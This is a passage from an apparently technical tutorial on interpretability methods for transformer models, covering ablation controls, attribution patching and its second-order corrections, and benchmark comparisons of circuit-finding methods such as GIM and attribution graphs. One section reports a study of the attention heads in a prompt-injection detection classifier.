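| Top 50 by an earlier method based on attention | 0.292 |
| Random heads, up to 50 | 0.358 to 0.402 |

Ablating the 50 lowest-ranked heads, which draw mostly on irrelevant text, did no more harm than ablating random heads. This suggests the result isn't circular, because if it were, ablating any heads that add to the answer's logit should do similar damage.

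This control is weaker than it looks. The study describes the two groups' contributions as equally large, but it presents the distribution of the heads' scores, which compare two parts of the text, rather than of their total contributions. A few heads have large positive scores and most have scores close to zero, so it is hard to tell how well the groups match.

The type of ablation may also favour the study's conclusion. The study replaced each head's query (the vector that determines where the head attends) with an average and left the rest of the head working, so the head attended to the whole text roughly evenly. This stops a head from picking out the hidden sentence, but it might barely affect a head that gathers its contribution from all over the text. Replacing the heads' outputs would be a fairer test.

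Results on other tasks are better evidence against circularity. Ablating the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on questions that track an object through a story. The heads were chosen without using their contributions to these answers. Accuracy on simple arithmetic and on recall of facts learned in training stayed near normal, so the ablation had not damaged the model's abilities in general. The effect on the two long-text tasks was less consistent in other models, and the older attention-based method sometimes found heads whose ablation did more damage.

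Ablating the heads as a group also reveals little about each one. When the same study patched heads one at a time, the ten with the largest effects included only two of the ten highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. The study therefore treats the top heads as important collectively, since some of them may do very little. Patching every head took about 100 times as much computation as the original scoring.

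### Matching the control to the claim

Random heads are a suitable control for the claim that certain heads matter more than others, but more specific claims need more specific controls. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an 8-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles by outputting one placement at a time. Each of the 729 possible placements, such as a 5 in the top left cell, is a separate token, so the model assigns a logit to every move, legal or illegal.

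Many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one region of the grid, such as a box or a group of three columns. Attribution suggested that these heads enforce the rules there. If a column already contains a 5, for example, the head covering it lowers the logits for placing another 5 in that column.

Kniazev and Fijalkow then mean-ablated three of these heads and measured the logits of illegal placements. As a control for each head, they used a region of the same type that the head does not specialise in.

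| Region the head covers | Change in illegal logits there | Change in the control region |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

General damage to the model should have affected both regions, so the comparison supports the claim that each head enforces the rules in its own region. However, the comparison covers only three of the model's 64 heads.

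The same study found a group of neurons in the final MLP layer that many attribution screens would have missed. Each neuron becomes active when only one digit is still possible in a particular cell. Kniazev and Fijalkow identified them by their activity, and only then projected their output weights through the unembedding. A typical neuron raises the logits of all nine digits in its cell by almost the same amount, about 3.00, and barely affects other cells.

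A logit difference between two digits in the same cell would therefore give these neurons a score of about zero. But ablating the neurons for a cell lowered the logit of the correct placement by 11.4. The neurons make the model more likely to fill that cell. They don't determine which digit goes there, since the correct one already ranks first in the cell 98.8% of the time before the final MLP layer. When two cells each had only one possible digit, ablating the neurons for one of them cut the probability of filling it by 0.59 and slightly raised the logit for the other.

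Later components can't explain the gap between 3.00 and 11.4, because only the final normalisation comes after these neurons. The gap probably arises because 3.00 comes from the output weights alone, while a neuron's contribution also depends on how active it is. To qualify for the group, a neuron's average activity had to be at least 3 higher when its cell had only one possible digit. Multiplying 3.00 by 3 gives 9, which is much closer to the measured drop of 11.4.

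Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) had more mixed results in *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*. They studied a classifier that detects prompt injections, which are inputs designed to override a language model's instructions. Their influence score for a head is

score = projection onto the output × head's share of its layer's output × layer's share in building the residual stream.

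They picked the top six heads for attacks that the classifier caught, and another six for harmless prompts that it let through. They then ablated each group on 30,000 prompts, about a third of which were attacks. The table compares heads chosen by the full score with heads chosen by the projection alone.

| Prompts used to choose the heads | Chosen by | Net loss of caught attacks | Net loss of correct harmless prompts |
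|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Full score | 257 | −50 |
| Attacks | Projection | 161 | −32 |
| Harmless prompts | Full score | 138 | 9 |
| Harmless prompts | Projection | 273 | −47 |

Among the heads chosen for attacks, removing those picked by the full score did more damage than removing those picked by the projection. Among the heads chosen for harmless prompts, removing the projection's picks did more damage overall, but the damage was to attack detection. The classifier missed 273 more attacks and got 47 more harmless prompts right. Removing the full score's picks made it misclassify only 9 more harmless prompts out of roughly 20,000, which is weak evidence that those heads matter for recognising harmless text.

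Bouger and colleagues suggest that other heads may compensate for the ablated ones. But their table has no random heads for comparison, so ablating almost any six late heads might have similar effects.

### What the screen leaves out

Ablation cannot reveal a component that the attribution screen left out. Attribution gives low scores to components that act through later ones. It also misses dormant backups. Conditional co-ablation can find these, but only once the main heads are known.

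Researchers can recover some of the earlier components by working backwards. Once they have confirmed a head that writes the answer, they can look for the components that determine where it attends or what it copies. Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the Mary and John circuit back from the name movers.

Studies can also reverse the order, ablating every component first and then using attribution to interpret the results. This is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* did it in larger models and found the late heads in Gemma that have an attribution of about zero.

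Screening with ablation instead can miss components whose loss the rest of the model compensates for. In GPT-2 small, ablating a single name mover has so little effect that a strict cut-off could exclude the heads that write the answer. Testing every component near the top of either ranking would avoid this, but it requires ablating every component first.

### Screening with gradients

Attribution patching is nearly as cheap as direct logit attribution, and it includes effects that pass through later components. The researcher runs the model on two prompts and then makes one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive the logit difference is to a small change in each component's output. If a component's output changes from a to a′, then

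estimated effect = gradient at a · (a′ − a).

The gradient estimate assumes that the logit difference changes at a constant rate from a to a′. Suppose the logit difference equals a², and a changes from 1 to 3. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, but the true change is 9 − 1 = 8.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct for this with the next term of the Taylor series. If δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives, then

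true effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

In the example, the second derivative is 2, so the extra term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which makes the estimate exact. In a real model the remaining error can be large, so they also tried splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

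| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction worked very well on some tasks and hardly at all on factual recall. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshot so far that it doubled the error.

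These errors can change which components pass a screen. In GPT-2 small, a layer 4 head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. A researcher who kept the top 20 would have missed it. After the correction, it ranked 12th.

Zhang and Wang recommend screening all components with attribution patching and correcting only the estimates that look unreliable. They flag an estimate when the second-order term is large relative to it. In Pythia-410M, one threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. Flagging requires computing the same term as the one-step correction, so this approach should save time mainly when the flagged components get the slower multi-step correction.

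Another method, Guided-AP, patches a few components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the estimates for the rest.

Integrated gradients, an older technique, averages the gradient at several points between a and a′. In the example, the average gradient between 1 and 3 is 4, which, multiplied by the distance of 2, gives the correct answer of 8. Applying this to each head separately is slow. Zhang and Wang estimate that it takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) explains that either gradient method can score single components or edges, the connections between two components.

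A gradient screen still can't find a backup component that writes nothing in either run, because a′ − a is zero and so is the estimate. It also doesn't separate direct from indirect effects, so researchers need direct logit attribution to find out whether a component writes the answer directly.

### Which screen finds the best circuits?

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, 2025) tests how well methods find circuits. Each method ranks the edges in a model. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked edges, ablates the rest, and measures how much of the model's performance on the task remains. It repeats this for circuits of different sizes and combines the results into one score.

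*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) tests a new method, GIM, on this benchmark. The average covers 11 combinations of model and task, and the other columns show three of them.

| Ranking method | Average | GPT-2 small, Mary and John | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Mary and John | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
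| Random | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Attribution patching | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |
| Patching every edge | not available | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |

Patching every edge measures each effect exactly, but it did worse than GIM in both Qwen tests. This may be because it changes only one edge at a time, so it gives low scores to edges that can replace one another.

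Edin and colleagues found that this kind of redundancy is common inside attention heads. Suppose a head gives half its attention to each of two tokens that carry the same information. If an ablation stops the head from attending to one of them, its attention moves to the other, because attention weights must add up to 1. The head's output then stays the same, although blocking attention to both would change it. The gradient is also close to zero, so attribution patching misses both tokens.

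GIM changes the backward pass to estimate what would happen if several such parts changed together. It computes the gradient as if attention were more evenly spread than it is, which keeps the gradient from vanishing. It also holds the normalisation scales fixed and corrects for double counting where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Suppose the model multiplies an input of 3 by 4 and by 5, then multiplies the results, 12 and 15, to get 180. The input's attribution under the ordinary gradient is 360, which GIM halves to 180.

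The benchmark score is higher for methods that find only the helpful edges. A score above 1 generally means that the circuits did better than the full model, which can happen when they leave out components that work against the right answer. On the benchmark's other measure, which is higher when circuits match the full model's behaviour, GIM was only about as good as integrated gradients. There is therefore less reason to prefer GIM for explaining everything the model does on a task, including the components that make it perform worse.

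Zhang and Wang found that GIM was less accurate than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. But they compared its scores with the effects of patching one head at a time, and GIM is meant to estimate joint effects. Even a method that estimated joint effects perfectly would score badly on their test wherever heads compensate for one another.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several screening methods worked particularly well in a competition that used the same benchmark, as did filtering out components whose contributions to the behaviour were unstable.

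### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's 2025 work on circuit tracing applies the two-stage design to learned features instead of heads and layers. The researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, made up of features that are meant to be easier to interpret than neurons. For each prompt, they record where the attention heads attend and the scale of each normalisation step, and hold both fixed. What a feature receives from earlier ones is then a simple sum, in which

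contribution of feature s to feature t = activity of s × strength of the linear routes from s to t.

These contributions form an attribution graph, which leads from the words of the prompt through the features to the answer. The arithmetic is the same as in direct logit attribution, but the target can be any later feature as well as a logit. The graph can therefore include early steps that have no direct effect on the answer.

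Holding part of the model fixed also means that the graph leaves out any effect a feature has by changing where a head attends. Baroni and colleagues note that treating the normalisation scale as constant is the most common approach in feature-based work, and this removes another way in which features affect each other. The substitute also reproduces the original MLP layers only approximately, so a graph could describe the substitute accurately and the original model badly.

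The researchers therefore test the graphs by intervening on the original model. They suppress or strengthen a group of features and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. If the change is smaller than predicted, the graph may be wrong, or other parts of the model may have compensated for the intervention. The same ambiguity arises when a head has a high attribution but a low ablation effect.
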